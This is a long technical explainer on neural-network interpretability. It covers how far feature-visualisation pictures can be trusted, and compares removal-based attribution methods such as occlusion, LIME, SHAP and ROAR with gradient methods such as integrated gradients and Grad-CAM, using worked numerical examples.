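The input that maximises activation can be very different from anything the network normally receives. Bladon and Bent reported predicted activations of 0.339 for their optimised face picture, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face, and −0.020 for random noise. The optimised picture's activation was about four times the photograph's, but this ratio is rough because they tried only one photograph and one drawing. Still, a real face evidently produces a much weaker response than the optimised picture, which alone gives no information about these weaker responses.

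Geirhos and colleagues formalise this concern as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, consisting of the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and those two activation values. An observer can use any rule to turn these four items into predictions for new images.

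An observer who always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualisation, for which

max |f′(x) − prediction(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

where the maximum on the left is over all images x. A second theorem gives the same sort of negative result for an easier task, which is to say whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

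Two linear units with two pixels are enough to show the problem:

u(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

v(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Units u and v both reach their highest activation, 1, when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. Their visualisations are therefore identical, although u responds mostly to a bright left pixel and v to a dark right one. If both pixels are white, u outputs 0.9 and v outputs 0.1. A prediction based only on the visualisations would be the same for both units, so it would be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

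The negative results hold for arbitrary functions, neural networks, trained neural networks, piecewise linear functions and functions that only rise or only fall. Knowing that the function is convex (bowl-shaped) could at best reduce the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if that limit is small. The visualisation is certain to reveal the whole function only if the function is constant or a linear function of a single number.

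If the fixed norm from the previous section replaced the pixel bounds, the best inputs for the linear units u and v would be proportional to (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), so the pictures would differ. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception, but it doesn't help much with deep units, whose best input isn't proportional to their weights.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for an unknown network, but it doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead. It is a worst-case result that needs only one misleading unit f′ and one image on which the prediction fails. The "trained networks" it covers are those that best fit some possible dataset, which need not consist of photographs. Training on real photographs might rarely produce misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often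 this happens.

The same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and behave quite differently elsewhere.

### Units that respond to several patterns

An accurate picture of one pattern that activates a unit may leave out others. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, which they call multifaceted because the patterns are versions of one thing. A polysemantic unit responds to things with no obvious connection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same neuron.

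Suppose that c measures how much an image looks like a cat and w how much it looks like a car, both from 0 to 1, and that a unit computes

a = max(3c, 2w)

Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two terms, one that reaches 3 for cats and one that reaches about 2 for cars. The search will produce a cat, and the nine photographs with the highest activations will probably all be cats too. But if the dataset contains ten cars for every cat, most of the unit's strong responses are to cars. If the unit adds the two terms instead, the search will probably combine them and may produce a furry object with wheels that resembles nothing in the dataset.

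Besides the varied starting images and similarity penalties of the previous section, Nguyen and colleagues list three ways researchers have tried to bring out the other patterns: blocking some of the paths through the network when computing the gradient, adding noise at every step, and activating a second unit at the same time. For example, maximising "bird" together with "apron" and then "bird" together with "candles" gives two different birds. These methods have had limited success. They also require someone to decide how different the pictures should be, and by what measure, without knowing how many patterns there are.

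A sparse autoencoder is meant to split a network's activations into directions that each have one meaning. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises such directions in a diffusion model. One direction was most active near three of the steps in which the model makes an image. At two of them, the search produced a human figure from several random starts, and the dataset examples also contained people, in various artistic styles. At the other step, the search produced plain images. The direction seems to have a single meaning at those two steps, but its role at the other is unclear from the pictures.

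Restarting the search also raises the problem of which result to show. Bladon and Bent ran five restarts for each of seven brain regions. All five pictures for the face region contained parts of faces, but the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. In their published grid of results, they replaced one of the five with the clearest face their method had produced, which did not have the highest activation either. They recommend choosing a representative picture by eye from several restarts, instead of taking the one with the highest activation.

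Choosing the most recognisable picture is reasonable for an illustration, but risky when the picture is meant to be evidence. Neuroscientists already knew that this region responds to faces. When nobody knows what a unit does, choosing this way favours concepts the researcher can already name.

Agreement between restarts doesn't establish what a region responds to. The most consistent pictures came from a region that responds to scenes and buildings, but they showed parallel lines. Bladon and Bent chose not to interpret these as architecture. Without the earlier neuroscience, someone could easily have concluded that the region detects lines.

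### Predicting responses from pictures

Several experiments have directly measured how much people learn from the pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel in Inception-V1, some that activated it as much as possible and others as little as possible. These images were either synthetic pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from the dataset. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the high one.

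The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and close to the 50% expected from guessing without any references, so the synthetic pictures are informative. But participants did better with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. With these they were right 92% of the time, answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic references, and were more confident.

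A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher for channels that looked especially interpretable than for randomly chosen ones, so the results are less likely to reflect an unlucky choice of channels.

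One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. I think a more specific version of the objection still has some force. If the reference photographs all contain grass, a participant can correctly pick the test photograph with grass, even if the channel responds to the animals standing on it.

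Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which matching backgrounds helps much less. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a greyish square of average colour covering a different part. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered. The task should favour synthetic pictures if they separate the causes of activation from things that merely accompany them.

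| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 92% (photographs) | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

In the second task, the alternatives to the synthetic pictures were photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. None differed significantly from the synthetic pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* measures an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, which was about 8 percentage points for the synthetic pictures. Two simple rules that need no reference images, covering as little of the main object as possible and covering the less varied area, already reached 63% accuracy.

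Careless answers probably don't explain the small benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 people online, gave them practice trials, and excluded anyone who failed any of five hidden checks. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. But the task has limits. The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and people did better when the two activations were further apart.

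Accuracy also varied widely between units. A few were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but most were close to chance or just above it, and only one was clearly below. The theorem allows for units whose pictures systematically mislead people, but these seem to have been rare in this sample. Pictures that told people little were much more common.

Making networks larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports further experiments with people, in which individual units were no easier to interpret when the model or dataset was larger, or when the architecture or training scheme was different. These experiments rest on the assumption that each feature corresponds to one unit, so they don't show whether directions would be easier to interpret.

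Geirhos and colleagues looked for a property that makes some units easier to interpret than others. For 84 units, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the search. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36). This fits the theorem's suggestion that simpler functions are easier to understand. However, a second measure of how straight the search path was had almost no correlation with interpretability, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

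### Visualisations as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of this. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as one tool among several. On this view, a researcher uses a picture to form a hypothesis about a unit, then tests it on real data. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the pictures to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with dataset examples.

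Researchers still disagree about whether synthetic pictures lead to better hypotheses than photographs do. The experiments with people give little reason to think so for natural inputs. But an average over many units can hide cases where a synthetic picture helps, such as the unit that seemed to respond to dogs' heads until varied synthetic pictures suggested it responded to fur.

A researcher can test a hypothesis only if it is stated precisely enough to be wrong. The procedure in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) starts with images that activate a feature strongly, images that activate it weakly, maps of where the activation occurs, and reconstructions of the image with the feature turned down and up. A model summarises this evidence in one sentence, which might describe a colour, texture or body part. The procedure then tests the sentence by using it to predict which of two images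 activates the feature more. A vague sentence, or one that describes only the background, should lead to wrong predictions.

When a network models the brain, researchers can test its activation-maximising images on the brain itself. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, generated images to maximise the predicted response of whole brain regions, then showed them to people in a scanner to check whether the regions responded as predicted. This test doesn't show which part of an image causes the response.

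The choice of test images can change what a unit appears to detect. Suppose an activation-maximising image suggests that a unit detects wheels, and the unit responds strongly to 90 of 100 photographs with wheels and 10 of 100 without. If only 2% of the photographs in the full dataset contain wheels, then 1.8% of the dataset is photographs with wheels that produce a strong response, and 9.8% is photographs without wheels that do. Only about 16% of the unit's strong responses are to photographs with wheels. A researcher who wants to know what the unit usually detects should therefore also test photographs drawn at random from the dataset, including ones with middling activations, and look at what the unit responds to when there are no wheels.

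## Removal-based importance: measuring what happens when an input element is missing

Often people want to explain a single prediction rather than a unit, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular loan application. The simplest removal-based score compares the output with and without one input element:

importance of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f is the output under study, such as a class probability. If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.3 after someone covers the dog's face, the face scores 0.6. A negative score means the element was lowering the output.

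Most models need a value for every input element, so it isn't obvious what "x without i" means. Much of the disagreement about removal-based importance comes from this ambiguity.

### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a method now called occlusion. In the resulting map, a low probability marks a region that the classifier needs.

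In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus took examples like this as evidence that the classifier was locating objects.

They also mapped how the square affected the hidden channel with the strongest response. This map didn't always match the one for class probability, so knowing what excites the most active channel is not enough to explain the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded mainly to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the channel responded to people's faces, while the class probability depended on a dog.

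The size of the square also matters. A small square can leave so much of a cat visible that the network's output doesn't change, and a large one can't show which part of the cat mattered. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels across, and chooses 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That choice is based on how the maps look, so it doesn't show that 35 pixels gives the most accurate scores.

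### Three choices behind a removal score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ only in how they remove elements, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results for each element. Five of the best-known methods differ in these three ways as follows.

| Method | Stand-in for a missing element | Behaviour measured | Summary |
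|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey or zero | One prediction | Change when one region is missing |
| RISE | Zero | One prediction | Average output over random masks that keep the element |
| LIME, for images | A default colour such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| SHAP | Samples from data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation importance | Values from other rows | Error over a whole dataset | Rise in error when one column is missing |

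Permutation importance is the only global method in the table. It shuffles one column of a dataset, so that each row gets some other row's value, and measures how much worse the model performs. Suppose a loan model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when someone shuffles the income column, but only to 89% when they shuffle the postcode. The model as a whole then relies much more on income than on postcode. This doesn't tell us why it turned down any particular applicant, who may have had a high income and been rejected because of their postcode.

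The sign of a score can depend on which behaviour we measure. Suppose a watermark makes a network call a cow a horse. The watermark gets a positive score if we measure the probability of "horse", but a negative score if we measure how correct the prediction is.

Any option for one of the three choices can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. When two methods explain the same prediction differently, it's worth checking which of the three choices differ before asking which method is right.

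### Two elements and four outputs

The choice of summary matters even with only two elements, A and B. Suppose a model outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.9 with both.

Removing one element at a time gives A a score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and B a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. These scores add up to 1.0, but the two elements together raise the output by only 0.8. Of that increase, 0.2 appears only when both elements are present, and it is counted twice because both scores include it. RISE would give 0.7 and 0.6, because it averages the outputs with the element present without subtracting anything. The RISE scores are only useful for comparing elements with each other.

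Removing one element at a time works worse when elements duplicate each other. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a model to call it negative. The model's output is 0.1 when both words are missing and 0.9 otherwise. Deleting only one of them leaves the output at 0.9, so each word gets an importance score of zero, as if neither mattered.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it was devised to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here, we start with every input element missing, add the elements back one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. An element's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the first example, A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. B adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8,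 the total change from adding both elements. In the film review, each word gets 0.4.

For n elements the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of elements that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the elements in S are present. The factor in front is the weight of S, the fraction of orderings in which exactly the elements of S come before i. With two elements, S is either empty or contains only the other element, and each of these sets has a weight of one half.

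Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions. They considered explanations that give each element one number and add the numbers up, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

1. The scores, plus the output with everything missing, add up to the prediction.
2. An element that is already missing from the input scores zero.
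3. If the model changes so that an element adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

This is a good argument for Shapley values as a summary, but the theorem takes v(S) as given, so two people who remove elements differently can get different Shapley values. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, point out that methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice, even when those axioms supposedly single out one method.

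Shapley values also don't show how the elements combine. If the four outputs were 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the effects of A and B would add, and the Shapley values would again be 0.5 and 0.3. But deleting A would lower the output by 0.5 in this model, compared with 0.6 in the original one. Someone who plans to change a single element, as an attacker might, would learn more from the simple removal score.

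Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, argue that this is a particular problem for language, where meaning depends on how words combine. One of their test languages consists of strings whose first two symbols are identical. Neither symbol alone gives any information about whether a string is valid. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore study methods that score pairs of elements as well as single ones.

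Another drawback is the number of model runs required. Removing one element at a time takes one run per element, plus one for the original input. Computing exact Shapley values means running the model on every combination of elements, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n elements. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 elements. A photograph cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ combinations. Software therefore samples combinations at random, but this can still take thousands of runs, which matters to anyone who pays for each query. For a linear model, Ancona and colleagues show that removing one element at a time gives exact Shapley values, provided that the baseline is zero.

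### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applies it to an image in four steps.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
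3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels are present.

The fit minimises a weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ) ]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is present in the copy and 0 if it is grey. The weight π(z) is larger for copies more similar to the original. The coefficient bᵢ is the importance score of superpixel i. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many superpixels can have a nonzero coefficient, for instance to ten, so that the explanation stays readable. For text, the elements are words instead of superpixels.

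In the two-element example, suppose the weight is 1 for the complete input, 1/2 for each input with one element missing and 1/4 for the empty input. The fit then gives A a score of 0.53 and B a score of 0.33, with b₀ = 0.01. It predicts about 0.88 for the complete input, where the model's output is 0.9. In Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee use different weights, which force the fit to be exact for the complete and empty inputs. They show that the coefficients are then Shapley values, which in this example are again 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

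Ribeiro and colleagues showed how useful such scores can be by testing a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on posts it hadn't been trained on. For one post, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The test posts had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem.

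LIME can only find causes that can be described in terms of its elements. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Greying out one superpixel leaves the others sepia, so no single superpixel explains the label. LIME's linear fit may also be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, though the user can check this by measuring the fit's error.

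The random copies are another possible source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. An easy precaution is to run LIME several times and disregard any ranking that changes.

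### Choosing a stand-in for the missing element

So far we have treated "missing" as if everyone agreed on what it meant. The two-pixel network from the first section shows how much depends on it. For the image (0.9, 0.6), the score for "bright" was 4 × max(0, 0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 2.0. Replacing one pixel at a time with three different baselines gives these importance scores:

| Baseline | Left pixel | Right pixel |
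|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.4 | −1.6 |

With a black baseline, the two pixels matter equally, and with a grey one, the left pixel matters four times as much as the right. With a white baseline, both pixels count against "bright" because both are darker than white. All three rows are correct because an importance score always compares the input with a baseline, and each row uses a different one.

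Black is a common replacement value for images, but a pixel that is already black then scores zero, no matter how much the model relies on it being black. A network might recognise a penguin partly by its dark back, and replacing the darkest parts of the back with black would hardly change the image. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, also needs a baseline and has the same problem.

Blurring a region avoids the hard edges of a black square, but Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove anything, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. A large object such as a mountain can remain visible after blurring. Filling the gap with samples from real data, or from a generative model, produces more natural images. But if a dog's face is removed and its body remains, a generator will probably fill the gap with another dog's face. The prediction then barely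 changes, and the original face gets a low score even if the classifier was relying on it.

Deleting a word from text can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a natural sentence that means the opposite, so the score measures the effect of a new claim as much as the absence of a word. With language models, researchers often keep the word's position and replace the word with an embedding of zeros or a padding token, which normally fills unused space. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that the resulting input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that the model may then behave erratically.

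Researchers can instead sample replacement words, either according to how often each word occurs overall or from a second language model such as BERT, which predicts words that fit the rest of the sentence. For "the film was ___ good", BERT might suggest "very", "really" and "not". Averaging the original model's output over these replacements estimates what it would predict if the word were unknown. This takes more runs, and the scores now partly depend on the probabilities the second model assigns to the replacements.

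*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and proposes a checklist for reporting them. It recommends treating the baseline as part of the result, and lists baselines suited to particular kinds of data, such as a paraphrase for a sentence. Knowing the baseline won't settle which one is best, but it lets readers see what a score was measured against.

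### Conditional and interventional removal

When stand-ins come from data, interventional removal draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the remaining elements, while conditional removal draws them only from cases that match those elements. The two methods give the same result if the input elements are independent of each other, which they rarely are.

A hypothetical loan dataset has two columns, "owns a home" and "pays property tax". Half the applicants have a 1 in both columns and the other half have a 0 in both. A model outputs the value in the home column and does not use the tax column. We want to explain its output of 1 for a homeowner.

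With interventional removal, the average output is 0.5 when both columns are missing. Adding the home column raises it to 1, whether or not the tax column is present, and adding the tax column never changes it. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the home column and 0 for the tax column.

With conditional removal, adding the tax column alone also raises the output to 1, because everyone who pays property tax in this dataset owns a home. Whichever column is added first gets the whole increase of 0.5, and the second adds nothing. Each column therefore has a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the model never uses the tax column.

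Jumelet and Zuidema describe a causal argument for interventional removal that looks decisive. The argument, due to Janzing and colleagues, is that removing an element is an intervention and should break the link between that element and the others, so it is a mistake to condition on the others.

One argument for conditional removal is that interventional removal runs the model on people who don't exist. To test the tax column, it uses a homeowner who pays no property tax, and nothing in training determined what the model should do with such a person. Covert and colleagues also argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard rules of probability. Conditional removal makes v(S) the model's expected output given what is known, so the scores measure how much information each element provides.

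Suppose a second model outputs the tax column and ignores the home column, yet gives the same answer as the first model for every real applicant. Conditional scores are the same for both models, 0.25 for each column, whereas the interventional score moves from the home column to the tax column. Treating the models alike seems right if we want to know what information the predictions reflect, but it's clearly wrong if we want to know which column a model uses.

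An attacker who can falsify one column at a time is asking the second kind of question, and so should use interventional scores. Falsifying the tax column would have no effect on the first model, even though that column has a conditional score of 0.25.

In practice, people have often chosen whichever kind of removal is easier to use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional removal, but conditional samples are hard to compute, so they approximate them by assuming that the elements are independent. This assumption makes the removal interventional, which Covert and colleagues describe as the default in the SHAP software. People who quote a SHAP value may therefore be relying on interventional removal without having chosen it.

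### When the stand-in changes the prediction

Covert and colleagues compare removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Covering a dog's face in a photograph with a grey square doesn't quite meet this standard, because it also adds the square, and the network may respond to that.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much this matters. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from each of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet. The transformer has a separate token for each patch, so they left the tokens for the missing patches out of the computation.

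When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, a ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares resembles a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

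The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions mostly had little relation to the original class. The vision transformer usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the original.

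Replacing black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or random colours for each pixel barely changed the results. Blurring reduced the bias, but partly because it removed less information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred completely. Very large patches also reduced the bias.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for both the transformer and the ResNet, the transformer showed much less bias. Leaving out its tokens instead reduced the bias further. The architecture therefore seems to account for part of the difference and the method of removal for the rest.

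They then examined how missingness bias affects LIME by computing explanations with eight baseline colours and comparing the highest-scoring patches for each pair of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. The transformer's explanations necessarily agreed perfectly, because a missing token has no colour.

A second, more informative test removes the patches that LIME scores highest. If these are the patches that matter, removing them should change the prediction sooner than removing others. On the ResNet, explanations made for it did about as well as random ones and those made for the transformer. On the transformer, its own explanations changed predictions fastest, followed by those from a second, separately trained copy of the transformer. Explanations from the ResNet had little effect.

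This is good evidence that the transformer's scores reflect something about that particular model. But both the scores and the test involve leaving out tokens, so the result mainly shows that LIME can predict the effect of doing so. The scores might do worse at predicting what happens when someone paints over a patch or replaces it with a different object, which is what an attacker would have to do.

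### Removing elements and retraining

A network trained without black patches may give odd outputs when it encounters them, so an obvious remedy is to include some in training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, its predictions changed much less readily. Its own LIME explanations now did better than random ones in the removal test. Retraining the transformer with missing tokens made little difference, which suggests that missing tokens hadn't disrupted its predictions much before.

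In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a related test of importance scores called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Jumelet and Zuidema describe it, the tester removes the highest-scoring elements from the data, trains a new model on the remaining data, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the task needs the elements that scored highest. Comparing this drop with the drop from removing random elements shows whether the scores are better than chance. Because the new model has seen the stand-ins for the removed elements in training, their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy.

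However, the test replaces the model whose behaviour we wanted to explain. According to Jain and colleagues, the inventors of ROAR acknowledge this problem, along with the computation needed to train so many models. In the loan example, the first model relied entirely on the home column, and its interventional scores correctly showed this. If we delete that column and retrain, the new model can use the tax column instead and be just as accurate, so the test would make the correct scores look worthless.

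A method can also score well without describing the original model. Objects tend to be near the middle of photographs, so a method that always highlighted the middle would remove a lot of useful information and cause a large drop in accuracy, whatever the original network relied on. In other cases, the mask itself could reveal the answer. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network could learn to recognise that shape.

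A large drop in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed elements held information about the label that was hard to get from the remaining elements. A small drop could mean that the importance scores were wrong, or that the remaining elements held the same information. Neither result shows which elements the original model used.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building models for which they already know the answer. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to tell valid strings from corrupted ones in artificial languages, until the networks made no mistakes on training or test strings. Such a network has presumably learned the grammar, so a good method should give high scores to symbols that the grammar links. With the right baseline, some methods recovered the rules. Performance varied widely, and success on these small languages didn't reliably predict how a method would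 do on a large language model.

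## Gradient-based importance, and how the three kinds of method differ

Removal-based methods must replace each element they remove and run the model at least once per element. A gradient scores every pixel of the unaltered photograph in one backward pass, but as the first section showed, it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of larger changes.

### From gradient maps to integrated gradients

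Simonyan and colleagues made saliency maps by scoring each pixel by the absolute value of its gradient. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the image (0.9, 0.6) has a "bright" score of 2.0 and a gradient map of (4, 4).

A gradient map does not reflect how much of an element is present. A nearly black pixel with a steep gradient gets a high score, even though it adds almost nothing to the output. The map also fails under saturation, when an element has already had its full effect and increasing it further changes nothing. The gradient is then zero, however much the element contributed to the output.

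Gradient times input deals with the first problem by multiplying each gradient by the value of its element:

score of i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the two-pixel image this gives 3.6 and 2.4, so the brighter pixel now scores higher. According to Ancona and colleagues, the maps also look sharper. But the scores add up to 6.0, while the network's output is only 2.0. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap with a decomposition. For a given input, each ReLU (the function max(0, x) used in many networks) either passes its value on or blocks it, so the network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are the gradients, and the constant is the combined effect of all the biases. In this example the constant is −4, which belongs to neither pixel.

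Gradient times input doesn't solve saturation, because a gradient of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, does. It averages the gradient over a series of inputs that lead in a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With a black baseline, the inputs along the path are darker copies of (0.9, 0.6). The unit h₁ stays at zero until the two pixels add up to 1, which happens at α = 2/3. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first two thirds of the path and (4, 4) for the last third, so its average is (4/3, 4/3). Multiplying this by the pixel values, 0.9 and 0.6, gives scores of 1.2 and 0.8.

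These scores add up to 2.0, exactly the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x̄)

Completeness holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the gradient times the step, and these changes add up to the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, so completeness can be used to check the calculation. With 10 evenly spaced points, the scores in this example add up to 2.4, and with 100 points they add up to 2.04.

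Complete methods can divide the total differently. Shapley values are complete too, but they give each pixel 1.0 here, because neither pixel can activate h₁ by itself. Integrated gradients brightens both pixels together, and the brighter one gets more credit. Ancona and colleagues explain that integrated gradients computes Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. They say it is unclear how well this suits inputs with a limited number of elements, some of which may matter a lot.

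Another property, implementation invariance, requires a method to give the same explanation for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Methods that use only true gradients have this property. Ancona and colleagues note that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can violate it because they replace the gradient with their own rules at some units.

### Grad-CAM: scoring regions

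Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by adding random noise to several copies of the photograph and averaging their maps. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al.) instead scores whole regions, using the network's last convolutional layer. Each channel k in that layer has a grid of activations Aᵏ, with one number per position in the image. The calculation has three steps.

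1. Compute the gradient of the class score z with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the gradients over each channel's grid, which gives the channel a weight αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of positions.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and set negative values to zero: map = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one channel responds to ears and another to grass, and their activations at four positions are (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is (1.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5). The final map is (1.5, 0, 0, 0), which highlights only the position with the ears.

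The last convolutional layer usually has a much coarser grid than the photograph, so Grad-CAM can't distinguish neighbouring pixels. Averaging the gradients can also remove a channel from the map even though it affects the class score. If the channel's gradient is +1 on the left of the image and −1 on the right, its weight is zero. The final step removes evidence against the class, such as the grass in this example.

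### Randomising the network and the labels

It is risky to judge an importance map by whether it highlights the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several methods with an edge detector, a simple image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output, although the filter doesn't use a network.

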